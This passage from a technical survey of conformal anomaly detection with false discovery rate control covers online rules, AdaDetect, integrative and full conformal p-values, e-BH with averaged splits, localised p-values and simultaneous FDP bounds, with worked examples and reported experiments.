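Rebjock and colleagues address the exhausted budget, which the literature calls "alpha-death". They note that anomalies typically make up less than 1% of a stream, and that the long gaps between them drive the significance level towards zero even when the p-values have no minimum.

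Their remedy is to forget the past gradually. At each step, the weight of every earlier flag shrinks by a factor δ. With δ = 0.99, a flag from 100 steps ago counts 37% and one from 500 steps ago less than 1%. The rule limits the expected value of

(weighted false flags) / (weighted flags + η),

where η is a small positive constant. Old spending fades along with old flags, so the level never has to fall below αη(1 − δ). For α = 0.1, δ = 0.99 and η = 1, this floor is 0.001, which a conformal p-value can reach with 999 calibration examples.

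This guarantee is weaker than FDR control over the whole stream. In a stream without outliers, a floor of 0.001 produces about one flag per 1,000 inputs indefinitely, all of them false. The guarantee allows this because false flags so far apart rarely carry much weight at the same time.

In simulations, Rebjock and colleagues varied the share of anomalies from 0.01% to 90%, with 100 series of 20,000 points for each share. As anomalies became rarer, the power of the ordinary rules fell to zero, while the decaying versions kept finding anomalies but raised more false flags. The simulations used p-values computed from the true distribution of normal data. On real server measurements, where 4.16% of time points were anomalous, neither kind of rule met its ordinary FDR target precisely, although the weighted version came much closer to its target. This was partly because the p-values were calculated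 assuming a Gaussian distribution, and each time point received the smallest p-value among all its measurements without a correction for taking the smallest.

### Readings that depend on their neighbours

Successive readings from one machine are rarely exchangeable, a problem that the nearest-neighbour stream detector of 2017 left open. Scoring a forecast's error instead of the raw reading can remove much of the dependence. Rebjock and colleagues assume that the remaining dependence reaches back only L steps. They delay the extra budget from each flag by L steps, so that no test's level depends on a p-value too close to its own. The resulting procedure controls a weighted mFDR. The delay doesn't help when the calibration set is fixed, because sharing that set makes all the p-values in the stream dependent, however far apart they are.

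Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, take their forecasts from foundation models, large networks trained on many series that can predict a new one without further training. The score is the absolute forecast error. Each past error i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the p-value is

p = (1 + total weight of past errors at least as high) / (1 + total weight).

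The method adjusts the weights so that recent p-values spread as evenly as possible between 0 and 1. In a periodic signal, it can learn to give more weight to errors from the same part of earlier cycles. For each reading, it computes a p-value for each of 15 forecasts, made 1 to 15 steps ahead, and reports the median p-value.

The guarantee limits the false alarm rate for one reading, not the FDR. At level α, the rate is at most α plus a weighted average of distances, each measuring how much the distribution of the errors would change if the new error swapped places with a past one. These distances are zero for exchangeable errors but unknown for a real signal, so an operator can't calculate the bound, although it does show why similar errors should get more weight. The bound also assumes the weights are given, whereas the method learns them from the data, and it applies to each forecast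 separately. Even if all 15 p-values were valid, their median could be α or below with probability up to 15α/8, because at least eight of them would have to be that low.

The measured calibration was nevertheless better than with simpler methods. Across seven collections of time series, using the forecaster Chronos, the average calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.038 for unweighted conformal p-values and 0.075 for a normal distribution fitted to the errors. The false positive rate, at thresholds chosen using the labels, was still 7.7%. For a sensor with one normal reading a minute, that would mean about 110 false alarms a day. An online FDR rule could not easily reduce them, because the settings let the total weight fall to about 99, at which point no p-value can be smaller than about 0.01.

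The nonconform package's selection function flags inputs by applying BH to a batch. Its streaming tools are conformal test martingales, which use betting to test whether the stream as a whole has changed, not to choose which inputs to flag. Their limit on false alarms holds only if each p-value is valid given the earlier ones. Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore describe their demonstration, which uses a fixed calibration set, as only illustrative. With a fixed set, a betting scheme that learns from past p-values could build up evidence of a change from quirks in the calibration scores, even if the stream had not changed.

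### BH on a moving window

A system can also apply BH to a window of recent inputs. Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023), in *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection*, cut series of 1,000 points into windows of 100 and ran BH on each window at α = 10%. The FDR within windows was on target, but over the whole series it averaged more than 20%. For example, if nine windows have no flags and the tenth has one true and one false flag, the average FDP over the windows is 5%, but half of the flags in the series are false.

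Over a long series, the share of flags that are false approaches the ratio of expected false flags to expected flags in one window. Krönert and colleagues estimate this ratio for BH at level α as α(1 + (1 − α)/(mπ)), where m is the window length and π is the share of anomalies. They lower the BH level to compensate. With m = 100, π = 1% and a target of 10%, the level becomes 5.3%. The estimate assumes that the detector finds nearly every anomaly, that the operator knows π, and that one extra p-value of zero adds about one flag. They support the last assumption with simulations but don't prove it.

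They use the plain fraction of calibration scores at least as high as the test score, without the "+1", because it makes detection easier. This generally invalidates BH, except when n = ℓm/α − 1 for a whole number ℓ. At these sizes, the plain fraction and the conformal p-value fall on the same side of every BH limit, so both versions flag the same inputs. Adding one calibration example breaks this equivalence. With m = 100, α = 10% and one anomaly, the measured FDR was 9.7% for n = 999 and 15.4% for n = 1,000.

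The main experiment used series of 10,000 normally distributed points, with 1% replaced by spikes of 3 to 4 standard deviations. The target FDR was 10%, and the moving calibration set held the most recent unflagged points. LORD could detect nothing with conformal p-values, so Krönert and colleagues also ran it with the plain fractions, which can be zero and so pass at any significance level.

| Method and calibration set | FDR, spikes of 4 | Missed, spikes of 4 | FDR, spikes of 3 | Missed, spikes of 3 |
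|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified BH, fixed | 10.0% | 2.6% | 34.8% | 66.9% |
| Modified BH, moving | 33.5% | 4.0% | 34.6% | 69.4% |
| LORD, fixed | 11.1% | 7.0% | 73.6% | 89.6% |
| LORD, moving | 7.5% | 5.2% | 62.7% | 90.7% |

Modified BH meets its FDR target only when the spikes are easy to find and the calibration set is clean. A moving calibration set loses its highest normal scores whenever the system wrongly flags them, which makes later normal points look more anomalous. When the researchers used the true labels to decide which points to keep, the FDR for large spikes returned to 10.0%. LORD's good results for large spikes depend partly on the anomaly rate. About one normal point in 1,000 scores higher than all 999 calibration points and gets a p-value of zero. This produces roughly ten false flags per series, which is few compared with about 100 anomalies, but if there were only ten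 anomalies, half the flags could be false.

### Deciding at once or once a day

Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs a day, ten of them outliers, and has 999 calibration examples and an FDR limit of 10%. If all ten outliers score above the whole calibration set, BH flags them all at the end of the day. LORD with its default sequence can flag only the first input, unless that input restores the budget. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that online rules are more conservative because they can't use later p-values. A decaying rule with a floor of 0.001 would flag the ten outliers immediately, along with about one inlier a day, but its proof doesn't cover a shared calibration set.

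Smaller batches shorten the wait but weaken long-run control of false flags. Krönert and colleagues estimate that with daily batches containing ten easily detected outliers each, about 10.9% of flags would be false over many days. With batches of 100 inputs containing one outlier each, the share would be 19%.

Rerunning BH on all the inputs so far whenever a new one arrives could withdraw earlier flags, which is too late if a flag has already stopped a machine. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) and *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data* (2026) present methods that make every selection final but can still select an input they passed over earlier. Both aim to control the FDR at every time step. A late flag may be useless for an urgent alarm, so a fixed cut-off with a known false positive rate is often better for that purpose, with a daily BH run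 to draw up the list for review.

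## Learning better scores without losing the guarantee (from 2022)

When flags can wait until the end of the day, the detector can learn from the whole batch before it scores any input. Split conformal p-values can't learn from the batch because their score is fixed in advance. They also reserve some of the normal examples for calibration, and the flags depend on how those examples are randomly split. Since 2022, researchers have found ways to loosen all three restrictions. Below, "reference set" means all the examples known to be normal, before any split.

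### Training a classifier on the batch

AdaDetect, the method of Marandon and colleagues, learns its score from the test inputs in four steps:

1. Divide the reference set into k training examples and n calibration examples.
2. Put the calibration examples and the m test inputs into one pool, without recording which is which.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the training examples from the pool.
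4. Score each member of the pool by the predicted probability that it belongs there, then compute p-values and run BH as usual.

Inliers occur in both groups but outliers only in the pool, so the classifier should give higher probabilities of pool membership where outliers are common. Suppose there are 4,000 training examples, 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, 100 of them outliers. A region that contains one in 1,000 inliers and one in ten outliers should hold about 4 training examples and 11.9 pool members (1.9 inliers and 10 outliers), so an ideal classifier gives a probability of 75% there. In a region with the same share of inliers but no outliers, the probability is 1.9/5.9, or 32%. Training only on normal examples gives a detector no basis for ranking one region above the other.

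Marandon and colleagues prove that the best score is any increasing function of the ratio of outlier density to inlier density. An ideal classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss function for neural networks, produces such a score even though most of the pool consists of inliers.

The guarantee still holds because the classifier treats the pool symmetrically. Swapping a calibration example with an inlier from the batch leaves the pool unchanged, so training gives the same classifier and the two scores swap too. This makes the scores exchangeable, so the p-values are still PRDS and BH keeps the FDR at or below π₀α, where π₀ is the share of inliers. Marandon and colleagues prove that Storey's correction also remains valid.

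A classifier trained to separate the calibration examples from the test inputs would break this symmetry. If it memorised the two groups, every test input would outscore the whole calibration set, and BH could flag the entire batch. An AdaDetect classifier can also memorise the pool, but it then gives the calibration examples high scores too. Overfitting therefore reduces its power without invalidating the FDR bound.

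### How much AdaDetect gains

Marandon and colleagues compared AdaDetect with conformal detectors trained only on normal examples. They used the sample sizes from the example above, with α = 0.1 and 100 runs per data set. The table shows the average share of outliers found.

| Data set | Isolation forest, normal examples only | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
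| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 76% |
| Credit card fraud | 39% | 85% | 80% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% | 52% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 47% |
| Musk (molecules) | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Handwritten digits (4s normal, 9s outliers) | 0% | 3% | 1% |

The average false discovery proportion never exceeded 10%. The classifier mattered as much as the method. On the digits, AdaDetect with a convolutional network, which is designed for images, found 93% of the outliers. A detector using the same type of network but trained only on normal images found 3%, so the gain came from learning what the outliers look like.

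A team can't try several classifiers and keep the one that flags the most inputs, because this favours classifiers that flag inliers by chance. Marandon and colleagues instead hold back some training examples as a trial calibration set, treat the entire pool as a trial batch, and choose the classifier that flags the most pool members. This choice never uses the identities of the pool members, so the guarantee holds. Choosing the neural network's settings this way raised its power on KDDCup99 from 52% to 74% but lowered it on the credit card data from 80% to 76%.

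AdaDetect needs enough outliers in the batch to learn from. In the theory, their share of a batch of m inputs has to be large compared with 1/√m, which is about 3% for 1,000 inputs, and more flexible classifiers need a larger share. Extra calibration data can also hurt, because it dilutes the outliers in the pool. In the earlier example, using 10,000 calibration inputs would make the two probabilities 84% and 73%, which are much harder to tell apart than 75% and 32%. Marandon and colleagues suggest a calibration set as large as the batch when the reference set allows it.

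### Using known outliers

Known outliers are sometimes available, such as a bank's records of confirmed fraud or a hospital's scans of rare tumours. A classifier trained on known inliers and outliers gives valid p-values if its score is calibrated on separate inliers. However, with few outliers and many features, it can perform worse than a detector that ignores the outliers.

Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, combine the two sources of evidence. They fit one detector to the inliers and another to the known outliers, and hold back some examples of each for calibration. Every new input gets two preliminary p-values. The first, u₀, is small if the input looks unlike the inliers, and the second, u₁, is small if it looks unlike the known outliers. The ratio u₁/u₀ then serves as the score. (Liang and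 colleagues use the inverse, with small values meaning unusual.)

For example, consider two inputs with u₀ = 0.04. One with u₁ = 0.5 resembles past fraud and scores 12.5. Another with u₁ = 0.02 resembles neither group and scores 0.5. This ordering helps if new fraud looks like old fraud, but hurts otherwise.

The ratio isn't a valid measure of significance, so the method calibrates it again. It calculates the ratio for each calibration inlier as if that inlier were the new input, then ranks the new input's ratio among these ratios. The resulting p-value is valid whether or not the known outliers are representative, because the proof requires only that the inliers are exchangeable.

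Liang and colleagues use the same idea to choose among many models, picking the one that best separates the known outliers from the calibration inliers and the new input taken together. If a detector turns out to give outliers lower scores than inliers, the method reverses the sign of its scores. In experiments with images, the combined p-values often had nearly as much power as the best single model chosen with hindsight, and sometimes more.

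### Conditional calibration

The integrative method creates a problem for BH. The value of u₀ for each calibration inlier depends slightly on which new input is being tested, so every test input has its own score function. The p-values may then lack PRDS. BH kept the FDR under control in the experiments of Liang and colleagues, but they also give a procedure with a proof, based on a general method that William Fithian and Lihua Lei published in 2022. Conditional calibration estimates, separately for each test input j, how many inputs BH will flag:

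1. Add input j to the calibration set and recompute the p-values of the other inputs. Set the p-value of j to zero, run BH, and let Rⱼ be the number of flags.
2. Make j a candidate if its actual p-value is at most αRⱼ/m.
3. Draw a random number ζⱼ between 0 and 1 for each candidate. Find the largest γ for which at least γ candidates have ζⱼRⱼ ≤ γ, and flag those candidates.

The first step treats input j and the calibration examples alike, so Rⱼ contains no information about which of them is the test input. Given Rⱼ, an inlier becomes a candidate with probability at most αRⱼ/m. Because of the random draw, a candidate adds at most 1/Rⱼ on average to the false discovery proportion. Multiplying the two bounds shows that each inlier adds at most α/m on average, the same bound that PRDS provides for BH.

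If there are ten candidates and every Rⱼ is 10, all of them survive the third step. If there are only five, the estimates were too high, and the step removes some candidates at random. For example, if the five candidates' random draws are 0.05, 0.15, 0.32, 0.7 and 0.9, only the first two survive. This pruning reduces power, and a second run may flag different inputs.

### E-values and repeated splits

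Ordinary split conformal detection is also random, because another split of the same reference set can lead to different flags. A team could repeat the analysis with many splits, but combining dependent p-values for one input usually loses a lot of power. E-values, whose expected value is at most 1 for an inlier, are easier to combine because the average of several e-values for the same input is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another.

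The e-BH procedure of Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(αk), and flags the top k inputs. For ten inputs and α = 0.1, the k-th e-value is compared with 100/k.

| Rank k | e-value | Required value m/(αk) | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | no |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | yes |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | yes |
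| 4 | 12 | 25 | no |

If the other six e-values are zero, e-BH flags three inputs. To see why e-BH controls the FDR, suppose it flags R inputs, including inlier j. Then eⱼ ≥ m/(αR), so the inlier's contribution to the false discovery proportion, 1/R, is at most αeⱼ/m. Since the expected value of eⱼ is at most 1, each inlier contributes at most α/m on average. This argument holds for any dependence among the e-values.

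Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, build e-values from a BH cut-off T on the scores. An input that scores below T gets zero. Any other input gets

e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of calibration scores at or above T).

The earlier BH example had ten inputs and 199 calibration examples, and four test scores and seven calibration scores passed its cut-off. Each of the four inputs would get 200/8 = 25, exactly the value e-BH requires for four flags, so e-BH flags the same inputs as BH.

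The method of Bashari and colleagues reduces the randomness by repeating the split, refitting the detector each time and averaging the e-values for each input. Suppose that every split gives four of the ten inputs an e-value of 50 and the rest 0. Over ten splits, four inputs receive the 50 nine times each and two others receive it twice each, so their averages are 45 and 10. To flag four inputs, e-BH requires each to average at least 25, and to flag six, at least 16.7. It therefore flags only the four inputs that received the 50 consistently.

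If the e-values had been 25 instead of 50, the averages would have been 22.5 and 5, and e-BH would have flagged nothing. The method therefore sets T with a stricter BH level than the final one, which produces fewer but larger e-values. Bashari and colleagues mostly use α/10. Their cut-off also omits the "+1" in the estimated share of false flags. A single inlier's e-value may then average more than 1, but the inliers' e-values still sum to at most m on average, which is enough for e-BH to keep the FDR at or below α.

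They repeated each analysis 100 times on the same data and measured how often the flags changed. With AdaDetect scores, averaging over ten splits made the flags more stable. On four real data sets in which 10% of the test inputs were outliers, power stayed similar. In simulations, averaging sometimes found more outliers than a single split when they were easy to detect, and fewer when they were subtle. Detections of subtle outliers vary between splits almost as much as false detections, so averaging removes both. With detectors trained only on normal examples, the researchers used 70 splits on the real data, which made the flags more stable but reduced power.

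Not every e-value would work here. A standard formula converts any p-value p into the e-value 1/√p − 1. With 1,000 calibration examples, this e-value can't exceed 30.6, so in a batch of 1,000 at α = 0.1, e-BH can't flag any inputs unless it flags at least 327. The simulated batches usually contained 100 outliers, and conversions of this kind had almost no power. The conformal e-value can reach 1,001, which is large enough for e-BH to flag as few as ten inputs.

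### Detectors that reuse the reference set

Repeated splits still leave part of the reference set out of each training run. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) studies three resampling schemes that use every reference example for both training and calibration. A leave-one-out detector fits one model for each reference example, using all the others. A cross-conformal detector divides the reference set into K groups and fits K models, each on all but one group. A bootstrap detector fits models to random samples drawn with replacement and scores each reference example with the models whose samples did not include it.

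In the leave-one-out version, the model fitted without example i scores both i and the new input. The p-value is based on how many reference examples score at least as high as the new input when both are scored by the same model. The guarantee is weaker than for a split because the scores come from different models. This weaker guarantee comes from work on prediction intervals by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, and it can be derived by treating the pairwise comparisons between examples as matches in a tournament.

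Let n be the size of the reference set. Together with a new inlier, this makes n + 1 players. Each pair plays a match in which a model fitted to all the others scores both, and the lower score loses (in a tie, both lose). The new input has p ≤ t only if it loses at most t(n + 1) − 1 matches. Suppose w players lose that few. The w(w − 1)/2 matches among them produce at least one loss each, so

w(w − 1)/2 ≤ w · (t(n + 1) − 1), which gives w ≤ 2t(n + 1) − 1.

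By exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples, so the false positive rate is below 2t. For n = 99 and t = 0.05, the bound is 9%. The actual rate should be near 5% if removing one example barely changes the model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The bound for cross-conformal detectors needs a further small correction. Kim, Xu and Barber proved in 2020 that the same factor of two holds for bootstrap prediction intervals, provided that the number of bootstrap samples is random in a particular way.

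Liang and colleagues remove the factor of two by putting the new input into one of the K groups before fitting the models. The new input is then treated the same way as every reference example, so P(p ≤ t) ≤ t holds again. This requires fitting K new models for every test input. Neither version comes with a proof that BH controls the FDR, since cross-conformal p-values generally lack PRDS, as Marandon and colleagues point out.

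### Full conformal detection for a batch

The original conformal anomaly detector used all its data for both training and calibration, but its guarantee covered only one input at a time. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) extends this approach to batches of inputs, with FDR control, and describes two main versions.

In the shared version, one detector is trained on the reference set and the whole test batch together, without labels to tell them apart. It then scores every example, and each test input gets a p-value by comparing its score with those of the entire reference set. Training treats all inliers the same way, so BH controls the FDR. But the detector also trains on the outliers and may score them as normal. Scoring each example with a model that wasn't trained on it reduces this problem but requires one model per example.

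In the separate version, each test input has its own detector, which treats that input and the reference inputs alike. The other test inputs can help choose the best model for this one. BH is no longer guaranteed to control the FDR, and Lee and colleagues construct an example in which the FDR exceeds its limit. They therefore calculate a conformal e-value from each detector's scores and apply e-BH, which keeps the FDR at or below π₀α.

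Conditional calibration can also increase power. Under the null hypothesis, any of the reference examples could equally well have been the test input. The method raises an e-value to the level needed for a flag if the raised version's average over these possible swaps is no larger than the original's. This can only add flags, and it involves no random pruning.

Neither version depends on a random split, so the same data give the same flags if the training algorithm is deterministic. An isolation forest is randomized, so its flags can still change with the random seed.

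The gain is greatest when normal examples are scarce. In simulations with 150 reference examples and α = 0.1, the shared version found more outliers than any split method at every signal strength. Part of the advantage comes from a lower minimum number of flags. For a batch of 200 inputs, some of which contained only 40 outliers, an even split leaves 75 calibration examples, so BH must flag at least 27 inputs or none. Using all 150 examples lowers that minimum to 14. AdaDetect did worst in these simulations, in contrast to its results with 5,000 reference examples.

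Lee and colleagues also searched for malicious prompts to language models. Each trial had 2,000 harmless reference prompts and a batch of 100, of which 20 were malicious. For each prompt, the separate version combined the three most promising of twelve models. Its power was close to that of the shared version with the best single model chosen in hindsight. It also generally beat split conformal detection, even when that method's model was chosen in hindsight too.

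The amount of computation varies widely. With 2,000 reference prompts and a batch of 100, the shared version fits one model per candidate and the separate version fits 100, not counting the extra work of raising e-values. If each example must also be scored by a model fitted without it, these counts rise to 2,100 and 200,200.

### Inputs that are unusual for their context

Three hundred bicycle rentals in an hour may be normal at 8 a.m. and very unusual at 3 a.m. A p-value that compares the count with counts from all hours would miss this difference. One remedy is to score the count by its distance from a forecast for that hour, but normal forecast errors may also vary in size over the day. Ranking each input only against others in its category, as Vovk proposed, works for a few categories but not for a continuous context such as temperature.

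Wu, Lu and colleagues introduced localised conformal p-values at the ICLR conference in 2025. Their method gives more weight to calibration examples with a similar context. Centring the weights on the test input itself would treat that input differently from the others and invalidate the p-value. The method instead draws a random point x̃ near the test input's context x and measures closeness from there. With H for closeness and ξ for a random number between 0 and 1, the p-value is

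p = [ Σ H(xᵢ, x̃) · 1{sᵢ ≥ s} + ξ H(x, x̃) ] / [ Σ H(xᵢ, x̃) + H(x, x̃) ],

where the sums run over the calibration examples and 1{sᵢ ≥ s} is 1 if example i scores at least as high as the test input and 0 otherwise. If the random point for an 8:00 count falls at 7:40, each example's weight depends on how close it is to 7:40. For an inlier, these weights match the chances that each of the n + 1 examples was the one that produced the point, so the weighted rank gives a valid p-value.

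Localising reduces the amount of data behind each comparison. If only counts from the same hour receive much weight, 1,000 calibration examples spread evenly over the day leave only about 42 to compare with. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calibrating twice. For each example, the method first estimates the share of examples in similar contexts that score no higher. This local rank becomes the new score, and the p-value comes from comparing the test input's local rank with those of all the calibration examples. A count at 3:00 that is higher than 99% of its neighbours can therefore be compared directly with one at 8:00 that is higher than 60% of its neighbours. The method also uses the other test inputs to estimate the local ranks, and corrects for the outliers among them.

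These p-values are valid for a single input, but the estimate for each test input treats that input differently from the others, so PRDS fails and BH alone has no guarantee. Wu and colleagues use conditional calibration to restore FDR control. Their theorem also assumes that contexts have the same distribution in the calibration set and the batch, which would not hold if, say, the calibration data came only from summer. Even when it does hold, the false positive rate at level t is an average over contexts, so it can be higher at 3:00 than at 8:00, although better estimates of the local ranks should reduce the difference.

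### Data, computing cost and guarantees

The table counts model fits for one batch of m inputs and one choice of model. "Reference set" means the method needs no separate calibration set.

| Method | Data needed | Model fits | Proved guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal with BH | training and calibration sets | 1, reusable for later batches | FDR ≤ π₀α |
| AdaDetect | the same, plus a batch with enough outliers | 1 per batch | FDR ≤ π₀α |
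| Integrative p-values | the same as split conformal, plus known outliers | 2, reusable | valid p-values; FDR ≤ α with conditional calibration |
| Averaged e-values, ten splits | reference set, split ten times | 10, or 10 per batch with AdaDetect | FDR ≤ α |
| Leave-one-out | reference set of n | n, reusable | false positive rate below 2t; none for BH |
| Cross-conformal including the test input | reference set | K per test input | false positive rate ≤ t; none for BH |
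| Full conformal, shared detector | reference set and whole batch | 1 per batch | FDR ≤ π₀α with BH or e-BH |
| Full conformal, separate detectors | reference set and whole batch | m, plus more to raise e-values | FDR ≤ π₀α with e-BH |
| Localised p-values (2026) | training and calibration sets, contexts and whole batch | 1 for the score, 1 per batch for the outlier correction | valid p-values; FDR ≤ α with conditional calibration if contexts have the same distribution |

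With thousands of normal examples and a batch containing several percent outliers, AdaDetect gives a large gain with one extra model fit. With a few hundred normal examples, the shared full conformal detector is a better starting point. A payment processor that must decide on each payment immediately can't use either method, but it can use integrative p-values, which need only past fraud records and the payment being tested.

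## What an average guarantee leaves open about one batch or one flag (from 2023)

The FDR is an average over many batches. Suppose a team with a 10% limit checks five batches. Four have no false flags, and half of the flags in the fifth are false. The average FDP is 10%, which meets the limit but doesn't help whoever reviews the fifth batch. An FDR of 10% implies only that at most one batch in five has an FDP of 50% or more.

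The limit also applies only to a level α chosen beforehand. Song and colleagues describe a scientist who tests 100 hypotheses with BH at 5%, gets two discoveries and switches to 10% to get more. In batches of ten inliers with 199 calibration examples, BH at 5% flags something in exactly 5% of batches, BH at 10% in exactly 10%, and so on. An analyst who starts at 5% and raises the level five points at a time until something is flagged will always end up with a list made up entirely of false flags, and one list in five will have a stated FDR of 20% or less.

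E-values allow a later choice of level, with a weaker guarantee. In e-BH at level α, each flagged inlier j adds at most αeⱼ/m to the FDP, where eⱼ is its e-value. Adding these up and dividing by α gives

FDP/α ≤ (sum of the inliers' e-values)/m,

and the right-hand side doesn't depend on α. Its expected value is at most 1, so the ratio of the true FDP to the stated level averages at most 1, even if the analyst picks the level after seeing the results. For the analyst who raised the BH level step by step, this ratio averages 3.6. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, use e-values in this way for conformal selection, a related task that picks inputs whose unknown outcome probably meets some requirement. Their method offers a series of possible lists, each with an estimated FDP, and the user chooses among them. But this guarantee is also an average, and the FDP of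 the chosen list may be well above its estimate.

### A limit for the batch in hand

A stronger guarantee gives an upper bound on the FDP at every cut-off t, and all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The analyst can then look at the whole curve of bounds and choose any cut-off.

The number of flags at each cut-off is known, so the task is to bound the number of inliers among them. Let F(t) be the share of m inliers with p-values at or below t. On average F(t) is t, or slightly less if t falls between two possible p-values. Gazin and colleagues use the joint distribution of the p-values, which follows an urn model, to bound how far F can rise above this average:

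P(F(t) > t + λ for some t) ≤ [1 + 2√(2π) · λτ/√(n + m)] · e^(−2τλ²), where τ = nm/(n + m).

For m independent p-values, a classical inequality gives the bound e^(−2mλ²). Apart from the factor in square brackets, the new inequality replaces m with τ, the effective sample size. Since 1/τ = 1/n + 1/m, τ reflects error from both the finite calibration set and the finite batch. With 1,000 examples in each, τ is 500. Enlarging the batch to 100,000 raises τ only to 990, because τ cannot exceed the size of the smaller sample.

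For n = m = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives λ = 0.062. If the batch contains outliers, fewer than m inputs are inliers, so m(t + λ) is still an upper limit on the number of false flags. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 inputs have p-values of at most 0.01 and are flagged. On average, about ten inliers would have p-values this low, which is 7% of the flags. The bound is 10 + 62 = 72 false flags, so with 90% confidence the FDP is at most 48%.

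This bound is loose because its margin of 62 is the same at every cut-off, even though the number of inliers with p-values below 0.01 varies much less than the number below 0.5. Flags depend on the small p-values. The Simes inequality gives an alternative limit of mt/δ, which shrinks to zero with t. This limit is tighter at very small cut-offs, but here it allows 100 false flags. It also grows in proportion to 1/δ, which makes it useless at high confidence, whereas λ grows slowly as δ shrinks.

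### Simulating the envelope

Song and colleagues get tighter bounds by simulating the joint distribution instead of using an inequality. For given n, m and δ, their method works as follows:

1. Simulate the p-values of m inliers that share n calibration scores, using uniform random numbers. Their distribution function is one simulated F.
2. Find the largest value of (F(t) − t)/√(t(1 − t)) for t between 0.01 and 0.99.
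3. Repeat this B times, add one infinite value to the results, and let T be the (1 − δ) quantile of the B + 1 values.
4. Set the envelope to G(t) = t + T√(t(1 − t)), capped at 1. Below 0.01, use its value at 0.01, and above 0.99 use 1.
5. Bound the FDP at each cut-off by mG(t) divided by the number of flags.

The square root in the second step is nearly proportional to the standard deviation of F(t), so the envelope is narrower where F varies less. The infinite value in the third step has the same purpose as the "+1" in a conformal p-value. Because the real F and the B simulated ones are exchangeable, the envelope holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any B. Increasing B only brings that probability closer to 1 − δ.

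The fifth step handles outliers, whose p-values can have any distribution. The proof replaces each outlier's p-value with an imaginary one, drawn so that all m p-values together follow the simulated distribution. The real inliers' p-values stay the same, so the number of false flags can't exceed the number of p-values at or below t in the resulting batch.

The table compares the bounds for the example with 150 flags. The two simulated values come from large-sample approximations, and the one for the curved envelope is probably slightly too low.

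| Bound, with 90% confidence | False flags allowed | Bound on the FDP |
|---|---|---|
| Simes, all cut-offs | 100 | 67% |
| Gazin and colleagues' formula, all cut-offs | 72 | 48% |
| Simulated, same margin everywhere | 58 | 39% |
| Simulated, curved envelope | about 22 | 15% |
| Exact, for one cut-off fixed in advance | 16 | 11% |

Simulation alone helps somewhat, but most of the gain comes from the shape of the envelope. As the last row shows, allowing a free choice of cut-off adds about six false flags in this example.

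Two refinements tighten the bound without using up any more of δ. The first uses the fact that extending the list can't add more false flags than inputs. If moving the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.02 adds only ten inputs, the longer list contains at most 22 + 10 = 32 false flags, while the envelope at 0.02 alone gives a bound of 37. The second puts an upper bound on the number of inliers. If all 1,000 inputs were inliers, at least 438 p-values would have to be above 0.5 to stay within the envelope. If only 400 are above 0.5, some inputs must be outliers, and the method replaces m with the largest number of inliers that fits the data, about 915.

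Song and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 50 features, using 1,000 calibration examples and batches of 1,000 inputs, a tenth of them outliers. They scored the inputs with a one-class support vector machine. The bound stayed above the true FDP at every cut-off in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90. With both refinements, the bound was substantially tighter than that of Gazin and colleagues at every signal strength and share of outliers tested. Limiting the number of inliers helped more when the batch contained more outliers.

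They also tested what happens when an analyst adjusts the level, using 30,060 pairs of drugs and biological targets. The analyst started with BH at 5% and raised the level five percentage points at a time until BH selected at least 5% of the candidates. The final BH level tended to understate the true FDP, while the simulated bound stayed above it. But the bound is conservative at any single cut-off, including the one BH picks, so it is looser than necessary for a team that always uses BH at one fixed level. Song and colleagues leave a sharper bound for that case to future work.

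### Many batches with one calibration set

The 90% confidence is over random draws of both the calibration set and the batch, so with any one calibration set the bound may hold in more or less than 90% of the batches a team checks. In the example, the exact limit of 16 false flags fails in at most 10% of cases overall. With a typical calibration set, a batch of 1,000 inliers exceeds the limit about 2% of the time, but with the unluckiest tenth of sets, it exceeds the limit at least a quarter of the time.

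The same problem affects prediction sets, where the corresponding quantity is the share of sets in a batch that miss the true answer. *False Coverage Proportion Control for Conformal Prediction* (2025) repeatedly split data sets and found that this share could exceed its nominal level in more than half of the splits.

A team that wants a limit for each batch under its own calibration set can compute calibration-conditional p-values and apply the classical inequality to each new batch. This requires independent scores, but the bounds of Gazin and colleagues and of Song and colleagues require only exchangeable scores. Those bounds therefore also work with AdaDetect, which learns its scores from the calibration examples and the batch together. On the Shuttle data, AdaDetect's scores gave a lower FDP and a lower bound than an isolation forest trained only on normal examples.

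### The last flag on the list

A low limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) for a whole list of flagged inputs can mislead someone judging one of them. *Conformal novelty detection with false discovery rate control at the boundary* (Gao, Roquain and Xiang, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10, with animals as inliers and vehicles as outliers. Each image's score was the total probability that a classifier gave to the four vehicle classes. The calibration set had 2,000 animals, and the batch had 500 animals and 500 vehicles. BH at 20% flagged 497 images. Theory limits the FDR to 10% here because only half of the batch were inliers, but 11 of the 20 flagged images closest to the cut-off were animals.

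BH allows this because it limits only the average over the list. Hundreds of obvious vehicles bring the estimated share of false flags far below the limit, so BH can also flag doubtful images at the end of the list. Statisticians call these flags "free riders".

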